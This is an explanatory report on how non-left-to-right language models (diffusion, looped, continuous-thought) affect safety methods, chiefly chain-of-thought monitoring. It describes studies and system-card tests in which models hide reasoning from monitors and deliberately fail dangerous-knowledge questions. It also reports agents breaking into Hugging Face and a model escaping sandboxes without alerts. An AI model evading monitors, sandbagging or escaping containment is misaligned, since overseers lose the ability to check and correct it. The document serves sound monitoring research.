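# Which alignment techniques assume left-to-right token generation

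## Left-to-right generation and its alternatives

A language model writes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Almost all language models in use today write from left to right. The model reads the prompt, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. Researchers call this autoregressive generation. The main methods for making language models safe were developed for models that write this way. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, run classifiers over responses as they appear, and read the models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Much of this works because the model produces text in order and doesn't change it afterwards.

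Diffusion language models instead begin with a stretch of placeholders or random tokens and turn it all into text over several passes. Looped models run the same layers many times before each token, and continuous-thought models do part of their reasoning in vectors instead of words. The day after Google showed its Gemini Diffusion model in 2025, a newcomer to the forum LessWrong asked *Which AI Safety techniques will be ineffective against diffusion models?* and wondered whether the half-finished states of such a model would be too incoherent to monitor. The question has no single answer because left-to-right generation combines separate properties, and each alternative drops different ones.

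### Five properties in one bundle

The mathematics underneath is the chain rule of probability. Write $x^i$ for the $i$-th token of a response with $L$ tokens. Then

$$p(x) = p(x^1)\prod_{i=2}^{L} p(x^i \mid x^1,\dots,x^{i-1}),$$

where every factor also depends on the prompt. The chain rule holds for any probability distribution over text. What sets an autoregressive model apart is that its network outputs each factor directly. If the three tokens of a short response have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the response has probability 0.09, and there is nothing left to estimate.

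Scoring a response is also much quicker than writing it. Writing $L$ tokens takes $L$ passes through the network, since each pass depends on the token sampled after the previous one. Scoring a finished response takes one pass, which gives all $L$ factors, because these models use causal attention, where the computation at each position uses only that position and earlier ones.

A model that generates this way has five properties that safety methods can lean on:

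- **Fixed order.** A token can depend on tokens to its left and never on tokens to its right.
- **Final tokens.** A token, once written, never changes. A model that has made a mistake can only add a correction further on.
- **Readable prefix.** The text so far is always an unbroken opening of the response. Anyone reading along has ordinary prose with the end missing.
- **Exact response probability.** The probability of a response is the product of its next-token probabilities, and one pass is enough to compute it.
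- **Limited hidden depth.** Only a bounded amount of step-by-step computation can happen between one written token and the next. Later positions can look up vectors from earlier positions, but only from lower layers, so no chain of computation that avoids the written text is longer than the stack of layers. Longer reasoning has to pass through tokens.

A provider can do much of the work of generation in parallel and keep all five properties, as speculative decoding shows. In this technique, a small, fast draft model proposes the next several tokens, and the large target model checks all of them in a single pass. At the first rejection, the procedure discards that token and the rest of the draft. *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) explains that a rejection-sampling step makes the remaining text follow the target model's distribution exactly, however bad the draft model is. A poor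 draft model only slows generation. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) puts the usual speedup at 1.5 to 2.5 times. Problems arise only when the model commits to several tokens at once without checking them against each other.

### Masked diffusion

The best-known masked diffusion model is LLaDA, which has 8 billion parameters. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained it from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens in *Large Language Diffusion Models*. Its network doesn't use causal attention, so every position can draw on every other, left or right.

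The user picks a response length and a number of steps, and the response starts as a row of mask symbols. In each pass, the network predicts all the masked tokens at once from the prompt and the whole row. The sampler then keeps some predictions and turns the rest back into masks. The noise level $t$ falls from 1 (everything masked) to 0 (nothing masked), and on a step from level $t$ to level $s$ the sampler re-masks a fraction $s/t$ of its predictions on average. With eight positions and four equal steps, it re-masks three quarters of eight predictions, then two thirds of six, then half of four, and then none, so it keeps two more tokens in each pass. In theory, the sampler should choose at random which predictions to keep. Nie and colleagues also tried keeping the predictions with the highest confidence, which is now a common choice.

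Masked diffusion has no fixed generation order and no readable prefix. Halfway through, a response may consist of its first word, most of its last sentence and gaps between them. The blog post *Uniform Diffusion Language Models* points out that masked diffusion, like autoregressive generation, cannot change a token once the sampler has kept it. Hidden depth is also still limited. Only tokens and masks carry over from one pass to the next, not the network's internal vectors, so the computation between one batch of written tokens and the next is a single pass through the layers.

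Dream 7B works the same way but began as an autoregressive model. In *Dream 7B*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) took the weights of Qwen2.5 7B and retrained them to fill in masks, using 580 billion tokens. Their results show a benefit of giving up fixed order. On Sudoku puzzles, where a later cell can determine an earlier one, Dream scored 81.0 and Qwen2.5 scored 21.0, though Dream was slightly behind on general knowledge.

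### Two cities and one network

A two-word example shows why the exact probability of a response is no longer available. Suppose a model must write either "New York" or "Los Angeles", each with probability 1/2, and its predictions are perfect.

When the model generates one token at a time, it writes "New" with probability 1/2 and always follows it with "York", so "New York" has the correct probability of 1/2.

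If the sampler instead fills both positions in one pass, the network gives "New" and "Los" probability 1/2 each in the first position, and "York" and "Angeles" 1/2 each in the second. Both predictions are correct, but the sampler draws the two tokens independently, so "New York", "Los Angeles", "New Angeles" and "Los York" each come out with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The last two are nonsense, and they make up half the output.

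Slower schedules repair the damage bit by bit. If the sampler takes $N$ equal steps and chooses at random which predictions to keep, the two positions settle in the same step with probability $1/N$. The probability of "New York" is then

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4N},$$

which is 1/4 for one step, 3/8 for two and 7/16 for four. A sampler that never fills more than one position per pass reaches 1/2 exactly.

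The network and its weights are the same in all these cases, so a response's probability depends on the decoding schedule and is undefined until a schedule is fixed. Even then, the probability is usually infeasible to compute, because it is a sum over every way the masks could have turned into that response. A 20-token sentence has more than two quintillion possible orders even when the sampler fills one position at a time. A real network's predictions are also not perfectly consistent with each other, so different orders give different probabilities.

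### The training loss and the bound it gives

Developers get around this with a quantity they can compute. LLaDA's training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\in S} -\log p_\theta(x_0^i\mid x_t)\right].$$

Here $S$ is the set of masked positions. Training takes a text $x_0$ from the training data, draws a noise level $t$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and replaces each token with the mask M with probability $t$ to produce $x_t$. The network predicts the original tokens, and the loss adds up the negative log-probabilities of the correct tokens at the masked positions only. Dividing by $t$ compensates for the small number of masked positions in a lightly masked text.

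This loss is never smaller than the average negative log-probability of the text under the model:

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(x_0)\right] \le \mathcal{L}(\theta).$$

Reversing the sign gives an evidence lower bound (ELBO), a computable number that is never larger than the true log-probability. A masked diffusion model provides this bound instead of the exact probability available from an autoregressive model.

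In the two-city example, take the text "New York" with the same perfect network. The noise masks both positions with probability $t^2$, and each then contributes $\ln 2$ to the loss. If it masks only one, the visible token determines the other and the loss is zero. Averaging $\frac{1}{t}\cdot t^2\cdot 2\ln 2$ over $t$ gives a loss of $\ln 2$, so the ELBO corresponds to a probability of 1/2. A sampler that fills one position per pass writes "New York" with exactly this probability. The one-step sampler writes it only a quarter of the time, which is *below* the lower bound, because the bound applies to an idealised process whose steps are so fine that no two tokens are ever filled in at once. Anyone who uses the ELBO as the probability of what a deployed diffusion model wrote is therefore making two approximations. The ELBO can be lower than the log-probability under the idealised process,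 and the deployed sampler can depart from that process by filling several tokens at once.

The estimate of this bound is also noisy. Estimating it for one response means masking that response at random many times and running the network on each version. Nie and colleagues reduce the noise by drawing the exact number of masks $l$ uniformly from 1 to $L$ and weighting by $L/l$, which gives the same value on average.

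In *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Min and colleagues (2026) don't use the bound to score LLaDA's successor, iLLaDA, on multiple-choice questions, a small sign that developers may not fully trust it. Instead, they start with a fully masked answer, reveal its tokens one by one in order of the network's confidence, and add up the log-probabilities. They say this is not a likelihood estimate, but it beat the likelihood-style score by 0.6 to 2.3 points on the three benchmarks where they compared the two.

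### Diffusion in blocks

A model can also combine the two approaches. Arriola, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Block Diffusion*, cut the text into blocks, apply the chain rule to the blocks, and use diffusion inside each one:

$$\log p_\theta(x) = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\log p_\theta(x^b\mid x^{<b}).$$

Here $x^b$ is block $b$ and $x^{<b}$ is everything before it. With one-token blocks, this is ordinary left-to-right generation, and the bound on the log-probability is exact. The bound gets looser as the blocks grow, and when a single block covers the whole text, the model is a plain diffusion model.

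The model has to finish each block before it starts the next, a restriction that *Set Diffusion* (2026) criticises as rigid and slow. The restriction helps oversight, because at the end of every block the text so far is an unbroken opening of the response that nothing later can alter. How much it helps depends on the length of the block. Checking a response every four tokens is nearly as good for a monitor as with token-by-token generation. With blocks of several hundred tokens, the answer may already be complete by the first check.

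### DiffusionGemma

Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma uses long blocks. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) announced the model in *DiffusionGemma* on June 10, 2026, and its weights are open. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) states that the developers fine-tuned it from Gemma 4 26B A4B, an autoregressive model. DiffusionGemma has 25.2 billion parameters, of which about 3.8 billion are active for each token.

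Most recent diffusion language models use masks, as *Audio-Native Speech Recognition with a Frozen Discrete-Diffusion Language Model* (2026) notes. DiffusionGemma starts from random tokens instead. Generation goes like this:

1. The network reads the prompt with causal attention and stores the result.
2. The sampler fills a canvas of 256 positions with tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary.
3. The network reads the whole canvas, in both directions, and outputs a probability distribution for every position. The sampler draws a candidate token from each.
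4. The sampler ranks the positions by entropy, a measure of how uncertain each prediction is. Starting with the most certain, it accepts candidates until their combined entropy passes a budget of 0.1, and it replaces everything else with fresh random tokens.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat, at most 48 times. They stop early once the average entropy falls below 0.005 and the most likely tokens are the same two passes in a row. About 12 passes is typical.
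6. The finished canvas joins the stored text for good, and a new canvas begins.

The entropy budget directly addresses the two-cities problem. On a canvas with only those two positions, each would have an entropy of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Accepting one uses up the budget, so the sampler re-randomises the other and predicts it again with more context. According to the report, predictions made in the same pass can still conflict.

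A later pass can also overwrite accepted tokens, because the sampler draws every position on the current canvas afresh in each pass. The report gives an example in which the prompt asks for the value of $7\times(\sqrt{111+10}-3)-9^2$, with the answer first and the reasoning afterwards. Gemma 4 writes −1, works through the steps, arrives at −25 and has to append a correction. DiffusionGemma also starts with −1, but because its token order isn't fixed and its tokens aren't final, it can change the answer to −15 and then −25 while the reasoning takes shape further along the same canvas. This takes five passes, and the finished response contains neither wrong answer.

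Limited hidden depth is harder to judge. Along with the tokens, each pass sends the next one a vector for every position that blends the candidate tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Information can therefore travel through as many as 48 passes without becoming a settled token. However, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) found in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* that a few readable tokens per position could replace these vectors without loss of performance.

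This design makes generation faster. DiffusionGemma produces about 20 tokens per forward pass and about 1,500 tokens a second on a single NVIDIA H100 chip. On the same hardware, Gemma 4 produces 204 tokens a second, or 303 with speculative decoding. The advantage holds when the machine is lightly loaded, but at around 32 simultaneous requests, autoregressive models begin to overtake DiffusionGemma in total output.

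The tradeoff is lower quality. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, DiffusionGemma scores 73.2 and Gemma 4 scores 82.3. DiffusionGemma can also write from left to right, and in that mode it scores 79.8. Because both modes use the same weights, a researcher can apply a safety method in each and see how much of the method's success comes from the order of writing rather than from differences in training.

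### Looped and continuous-thought models

Looped models are a much milder departure. An ordinary transformer passes its input through a stack of $L$ layers once before producing each token, while a looped model passes it through the same stack several times. With $U$ loops, the model has the computational depth of $L \times U$ layers but the parameters of only $L$, according to *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (2026).

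The Ouro models, introduced by Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, run each token through their layers up to four times. According to *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026), the 1.4-billion-parameter model has 24 layers and the 2.6-billion-parameter model has 48, so the larger can apply up to 192 layers of computation per token. After each loop, a small gate estimates whether another is worthwhile, so easy tokens can exit early. Zhu and colleagues report that the two models match ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks.

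*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that repeats only its middle layers. It has two layers at the start, four that repeat and two at the end. With 32 repetitions, these 8 distinct layers produce 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers of computation. The user can raise the number of repetitions when running the model.

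The loops all run before a token appears and change nothing afterwards. Zhu and colleagues train Ouro on the usual next-token loss, $-\log p_\theta^{(t)}(x_{i+1}\mid x_{1:i})$, adding only the superscript $t$ for the number of loops. The attention is causal, so fixed order holds. The model writes one token at a time and never revises it, so final tokens and readable prefix hold. The output after the last loop is an ordinary next-token distribution, so the chain rule gives an exact response probability. One pass over a finished response still yields every factor, though the pass takes longer because it includes the loops. Huginn starts its loop from a random vector, so its probabilities are exact only for a given starting vector, though Geiping and colleagues designed the model so that the loop would settle to the same state from any start.

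So looped models lose one property, limited hidden depth. Any given number of loops still limits the depth, but that limit is now a setting and can be many times the number of layers.

Continuous-thought models go further and do some of their reasoning without generating tokens. The standard example is Coconut, introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024). A model that reasons step by step normally turns its last hidden vector into a token, which becomes part of its input for the next step. After a marker that opens the latent phase, Coconut instead feeds the vector itself back in as the next input, and repeats this until a closing marker returns it to generating text. Hao and colleagues train the model in stages, starting with written reasoning and replacing its steps with vectors one at a time, from the first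 step onward.

Each vector adds another full forward pass that produces no written token. The model still generates written tokens from left to right and assigns them probabilities, but the reasoning has no such probabilities, because, as Hao and colleagues note, the next-token distribution is undefined during the latent phase. Scoring a written answer also takes more computation. If $n$ vectors precede the answer, the network needs $n+1$ sequential passes, because each vector depends on the last.

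### Which generator keeps which property

| Generator | Fixed order | Final tokens | Readable prefix | Exact response probability | Limited hidden depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Left-to-right with speculative decoding | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Masked diffusion (LLaDA, Dream) | No | Yes | No | No, only a bound | Yes |
| Masked diffusion in blocks | Between blocks | Yes | At the end of each block | No, but a tighter bound for short blocks | Yes |
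| DiffusionGemma | Between canvases | Once the canvas is finished | At the end of each canvas | No | Only if the vectors between passes are readable |
| Looped (Ouro, Huginn) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Continuous-thought (Coconut) | Yes, for written tokens | Yes | Yes, for written tokens | For the written answer only, in several passes | No |

Diffusion models and looped models break mostly different safety methods. A method that fails on LLaDA, a diffusion model, because it needs to read the response from the beginning should work unchanged on Ouro, a looped model. A method that relies on the model having to write out long reasoning should work on LLaDA but fail on Ouro.

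### How common the alternatives are in late 2026

Left-to-right models still dominate, as the DiffusionGemma team wrote in August 2026. In June, Engels and colleagues also described most frontier systems as left-to-right. Speculative decoding is a standard way to serve these models.

Diffusion models are used commercially where speed matters. Inception sells access to its Mercury models and released the latest, Mercury 3, in October 2026. Open-weight models include DiffusionGemma, which Google calls experimental, NVIDIA's 14-billion-parameter Nemotron Diffusion, and a 100-billion-parameter descendant of LLaDA. They trail autoregressive models in quality, though the gap may be due as much to training as to architecture. iLLaDA slightly outscored Qwen2.5 7B on average before instruction training (63.9 against 63.3) but fell well behind it afterwards (67.1 against 77.1). Nie and colleagues attribute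 much of the later gap to the reinforcement learning that Qwen2.5 received and iLLaDA did not.

The public looped models are small. They include Ouro, Huginn and Nanbeige-4.2-3B, which loops twice. Huginn remains a research model, and *Late Entry in Looped Language Models* (2026) left out two harder benchmarks because Huginn's scores on them were close to chance. Looping may already be far more widespread if the rumours about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are true. Raschka (2026) discusses them as rumours in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*. Continuous-thought models have been confined to research. Hao and colleagues ran their Coconut experiments on GPT-2, a model from 2019, and when *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reproduced the method, the largest model had 4 billion parameters.

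## Chain-of-thought monitoring of looped and latent-reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they act or answer. A developer can have a second model read this text and flag anything suspicious. This works well because models that cheat on a task often write something like "Let's hack" first. It depends on the important reasoning appearing in the text, and looped and continuous-thought models can do more of that reasoning without writing it down.

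### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

The standard argument for chain-of-thought monitoring comes from *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a paper by about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and elsewhere. The argument is that each dependent step of a calculation uses at least one layer, so a model that has used all its layers must write a token before it can continue.

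Suppose a task takes 200 steps, each depending on the one before, and a model with 48 layers can do one step per layer. The model needs five passes, so its intermediate results must go through written text at least four times, and a monitor can read that text.

Korbak and colleagues argue that the chain of thought is unlikely to be gibberish, because models learn from human text and so tend to use words in their reasoning much as people do. Their "externalized reasoning property" is the combined claim that, on sufficiently hard tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory and humans can by default understand it.

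On easier tasks, the model doesn't need to write out its reasoning, though it may do so out of habit. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this *propensity* to think out loud from the *necessity* of doing so. A monitor that depends on propensity is less reliable, because training or instructions can change a habit. Even when the model must think out loud, a monitor can still miss dangerous behavior. The model might write down the harmless part of its reasoning and do the incriminating part internally, and some dangerous actions may take hardly any reasoning.

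This argument depends on limited hidden depth, not on token order. A model that filled in its reasoning in random order would still have to put intermediate results into tokens if only tokens carried over between passes. A looped model weakens the argument even though it writes strictly from left to right. If the 48 layers run four times per token, as in the larger Ouro model, the 200-step task needs only one intermediate token, and with five loops it needs none.

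### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind (2026) turned hidden depth into a measurable quantity. *Opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest path through a model's computation that avoids every human-readable state. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* makes the definition exact enough to calculate. It treats the model as a circuit of small gates, each taking two 32-bit values and returning one, and counts the gates along the longest unreadable path. For a standard transformer with $n$ layers, hidden vectors of width $d$ and a context of $s$ tokens, the depth is roughly

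$$n\left(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 s\rceil+17\right).$$

In a model with 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and a context of 131,072 tokens, each layer contributes 4 × 12 + 17 + 17 = 82, so the total depth is 4,920. The depth stays the same even if the model writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning, because each written token resets the count.

Looping multiplies the depth by the number of loops. Two loops through the 60 layers give a depth of 9,840, the same as an ordinary 120-layer model. So, as Redwood Research acknowledges, we can't infer much about how much hidden reasoning a model can do just from knowing that it is looped; the total depth matters. No open-weight model that reasons in text exceeds a depth of about 17,000. Continuous-thought models can go much deeper, because each vector they feed back adds another full pass. A hundred such vectors would give the 60-layer example model a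 depth of 492,000.

Opaque serial depth uses a deliberately lenient definition of readable text. If a model learned in pretraining to produce ordinary text at some point in its computation, its tokens there count as readable even if later training turns them into nonsense. The measure therefore tracks how much a model could compute outside those tokens. Researchers need behavioural tests to assess whether the model is candid in what it does write.

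### How researchers measure monitorability

Monitorability is how well a monitor can infer what a model is doing from what it writes. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes three ways to test it. An intervention test makes a controlled change to the input, such as adding a hint, and checks whether the monitor detects the effect on the reasoning. A process test uses problems with known solutions and checks whether the model took a valid route to the answer. In an outcome-property test, the monitor predicts a feature of the output, such as whether the model's code cheats on its unit tests.

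Their score, g-mean squared, multiplies two rates:

$$\text{g-mean}^2=\text{true positive rate}\times\text{true negative rate}.$$

Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 1,000 runs. The monitor flags 80 of those runs and wrongly flags 90 of the other 900. The true positive rate is 0.8 and the true negative rate is 0.9, so the score, which is their product, is 0.72. A monitor that never flags anything would be right in 90% of runs but would score 0 × 1 = 0, and a monitor that flags everything would also score 0.

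With this measure, Guan and colleagues found that monitors given the chain of thought did better than monitors given only the model's actions, and that longer chains were usually easier to monitor. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's April 2026 release of most of the test data and the scoring code.

### More loops on the same model

The cleanest way to measure the effect of hidden depth is to change the number of loops while keeping the weights fixed. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) did this in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, running the reasoning versions of Ouro-1.4B and Ouro-2.6B with four loops (the default), six and eight.

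Wang and colleagues used intervention tests on eight sets of questions. In five sets, the prompt contained the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three, it contained an extra condition that the model was supposed to take into account. A monitor then read the chain of thought and judged whether the model mentioned this information and relied on it. They repeated everything under two stress tests. In one, they told the model to conceal the information, and in the other, they warned it about a monitor and told it to avoid detection.

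Their score differs from g-mean squared. Suppose the model gets 40% of attempts right without the guess and 80% with it. Then at least half of its successes with the guess must be due to the guess, and a good monitor should flag at least half of them. If it flags 30% of them, the score is 0.3 / 0.5 = 60%. The score is capped at 100% and has no penalty for false alarms, so a monitor that flagged everything would score 100%.

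For Ouro-1.4B under the instruction to conceal, monitorability fell on three of the eight sets:

| Question set | Monitorability, 4 → 8 loops | Correct answers, 4 → 8 loops | Tokens written, 4 → 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% → 41.8% | 54.0% → 49.0% | 10,276 → 10,592 |
| Science | 40.8% → 23.6% | 52.4% → 59.3% | 7,082 → 7,432 |
| Engineering | 54.4% → 43.6% | 64.2% → 56.7% | 7,693 → 8,033 |

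With eight loops, the model wrote slightly more but gave the monitor less useful evidence. Across both models, all eight sets and both stress tests, changes in monitorability did not correlate significantly with changes in accuracy (ρ = −0.126) or length (ρ = 0.248). In one logic puzzle, the model had to work out which of five students wrote which chapter of a philosophy book. With four loops, its chain of thought contained 22 passages that drew on the user's guess. With six loops, it contained 6, in which the model treated the guess as a check on its own work. With eight loops, it contained none, though the answer still matched the guess.

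Monitorability from the chain of thought barely changed on the other five sets, including two on health and safety that also presented the answer as a guess. Wang and colleagues don't have a full explanation for the difference.

I would read the drop as real but limited evidence.

Ouro normally uses four loops, so some of the change could come from running it outside its usual range with eight. The logic set has only 50 questions. The tests also concern propensity more than necessity, because copying a guess from the prompt takes so little reasoning that a model with four loops could also do it silently. The extra loops seem to have made Ouro better at following an instruction to keep quiet, which is a different effect from the one Korbak and colleagues feared.

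Wang and colleagues also compared a looped model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. Under the instruction to conceal, Nanbeige averaged 78.8%, and the others ranged from 66.2% to 79.3%. Without that instruction, Nanbeige scored higher than all six. These models differ in training data and much else, and Nanbeige loops only twice, so the comparison mainly shows that a small amount of looping need not ruin monitorability. However, in a September 2026 post that Wang and colleagues cite, Kuhn, evhu and Westover reported that deep recurrent models were less robustly monitorable than normal ones in the setting they tried.

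### When the reasoning is in vectors

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, found that monitoring often doesn't collapse for continuous-thought models, even though they leave the monitor no reasoning to read. They compared four versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model. One answered directly, one wrote out its reasoning, and two reasoned in vectors, one trained with CODI and the other with SIM-CoT. Both methods train the model to imitate a teacher that reasons in text, and SIM-CoT also trains a decoder to reconstruct each written step from the matching vector.

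The prompt again contained a hint with the correct answer. Ferreira and colleagues counted the model as relying on the hint only if its answer changed when the hint was removed, so a monitor couldn't succeed just by comparing the answer with the hint. Some of the models made little use of hints at first, and the researchers fine-tuned them all until they did. They scored monitors by AUROC, the chance that a monitor rates a random case of hint reliance as more suspicious than a random case without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

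On grade-school maths, a monitor that could read the reasoning beat monitors given only an answer, because a model that copies a hint often leaves a calculation that ends in a different number. The answer contradicted the last computed step in 79% of cases where the model relied on a hint and 4% of other cases. The reasoning was much less useful on commonsense questions, since a model can write a plausible justification for almost any option, and the corresponding rates were 26% and 7%. To check this explanation, Ferreira and colleagues swapped in reasoning from unrelated questions wherever the model had relied on the hint. The artificial mismatch raised the monitor's score from 0.68 to 0.82.

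In most cases, the best monitor was a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations at the answer, which used no text. On a second maths dataset that the probes hadn't trained on, they scored between 0.85 and 0.91 for all four versions of the model. On a second set of commonsense questions, the probe scored 0.76 for the model with written reasoning, 0.74 for CODI and 0.53 for SIM-CoT, which is close to chance.

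A probe needs labelled examples of the behaviour it detects, which developers may not have for misbehaviour they haven't seen before. The models are also tiny, they reason in a few short steps, and copying a hint requires no planning. The study shows that a monitor can recover a simple fact about a model's behaviour without a readable trace, but following a long plan that exists only in vectors would be much harder.

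### GPT-6 Astra

These questions became urgent when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, and much better at controlling what it writes there. In one test, OpenAI gave the models arbitrary instructions about their reasoning, such as to alternate capital and lower-case letters. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. High scores are concerning because a model that can follow such instructions may also be able to leave out incriminating information.

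In a more direct test, OpenAI told the models to fail deliberately on questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor reading only the chain of thought caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate failures but fewer than 11% of Astra's. In another test, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Although it wasn't told to hide anything, Astra wrote much less reasoning, and in some successful attacks it wrote none. Monitors that could also see its actions caught all of these attacks.

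One experiment comes close to directly testing the necessity argument. OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve maths problems during a programming job and hide the answers in its code. The problems take Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, so it needed to reason in text. Astra solved them, but a monitor that could see its reasoning and actions always detected the hidden work. OpenAI concluded that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that don't require a chain of thought.

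The blog post *Astra is hard to monitor* disputes that conclusion by comparing a model to someone plotting a revolution, who can make good use of a notebook that the secret police read as long as they only write down things like train times. A model could likewise do the innocent-looking part of a plan in text and the rest without writing it down. Astra can also do more unwritten reasoning than Sol. AISI estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Astra can solve maths problems that take humans 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol.

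None of this establishes how Astra does it, and OpenAI hasn't published the architecture. Around the time of the release, Amir Efrati of The Information reported, citing a person with knowledge of the model's development, that Astra uses recurrent depth, another name for looping. Efrati wrote that the effect on monitoring wasn't necessarily a significant issue in Astra, but that people inside OpenAI and elsewhere worried about developers pushing the technique further. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* notes that the article likened OpenAI's approach to the design of Huginn.

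Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He had not yet seen the system card, and he accepted that the amount of looping appeared limited. He mainly feared that OpenAI or a competitor would next add loops until the model did nearly all its reasoning in vectors. One reason for his concern was that when OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in an earlier incident, investigators relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning to work out what happened.

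Within hours, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned that confused reporting could set off "a race into unmonitorability". He said the computational depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Some of the alarmed commentators found this reassuring. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability. Greenblatt also co-wrote that paper.

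Pachocki's figure rules out anything like a continuous-thought model with hundreds of hidden passes. It is compatible with modest looping, since running a few layers twice can add up to no more depth than running many layers once. But even a factor of two is large, because Redwood Research equates a doubling of depth with years of ordinary scaling. If Sol also falls within Pachocki's range, it could have half of GPT-4's depth and Astra could have double, which would make Astra four times as deep as Sol, its predecessor.

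Raschka argues, according to Sify's summary of his article, that there is no public confirmation that looping explains Astra's monitorability, and that the link is much weaker than some headlines suggested.

The best argument for continued worry is that a looped model's depth can easily be increased after training. In the comments on *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, its author observes that a developer can train such a model mostly with few loops and then run it with many. Geiping and colleagues rarely used 64 loops when training Huginn, yet the model could make use of 64 afterwards. To get an ordinary transformer that deep, a developer would have to build and train a new one.

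### Architecture or better pretraining?

OpenAI's explanation is that Astra is smarter. Tomek Korbak, the lead author of the 2025 paper, who was then at OpenAI, attributed the decline to this jump in intelligence, not to Astra's architecture or to direct training pressure on its chain of thought. If that's right, avoiding loops won't be enough to preserve CoT monitoring.

The necessity argument allows for this, because limited hidden depth restricts how many steps a model can take between tokens, not how much it does in each step. If better training teaches the 48-layer model a shortcut that cuts the 200-step task to 40 steps, the model no longer needs to write out its reasoning, even though its opaque serial depth hasn't changed.

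*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., OpenAI, 2026) studied two proxies for monitorability, namely how well models perform without a chain of thought and how well they control their chain of thought. Performance without a chain of thought improved with some architectural changes and as the base model's perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token of ordinary text, so lower perplexity means better pretraining. Control over the chain of thought had other causes, and both reinforcement learning and training on model-written text could increase it. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity and also argues that architecture can add to the effect.

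*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports, based on AISI's tests, that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, Astra could solve problems without written reasoning that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no model tested earlier had got past about 6 minutes. The news report adds that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when asked, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

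Some of the decline is unrelated to reading chains of thought. AISI also asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. When Claude Mythos 5.2 did try to escape the weakest sandbox, it succeeded without triggering an alert 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that Astra's jump is too big for better pretraining alone to explain. It estimates that a model of Astra's general ability would manage 5 to 9 minutes without written reasoning, well short of the 30 that AISI first measured. AISI warned that its own estimate might be inflated if Astra had seen similar problems in training. The rise in Astra's control over its reasoning is also odd. In March 2026, OpenAI found that models' control over their reasoning quickly decreased with more post-training, while Korbak reported that Astra's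 increased during reinforcement learning. Something about the training seems to have changed, and extra depth wouldn't obviously explain it.

The Ouro experiment shows that loops alone can reduce monitorability, at least for a small model under instructions to conceal. OpenAI's study shows that better pretraining makes models better able to work without text. Determining how much each contributed in Astra's case would require comparing two versions of the model that differ only in looping, and OpenAI has published no such comparison. Redwood Research considers the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant factor, though the evidence is also consistent with depth being a minor one.

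### Keeping the reasoning visible

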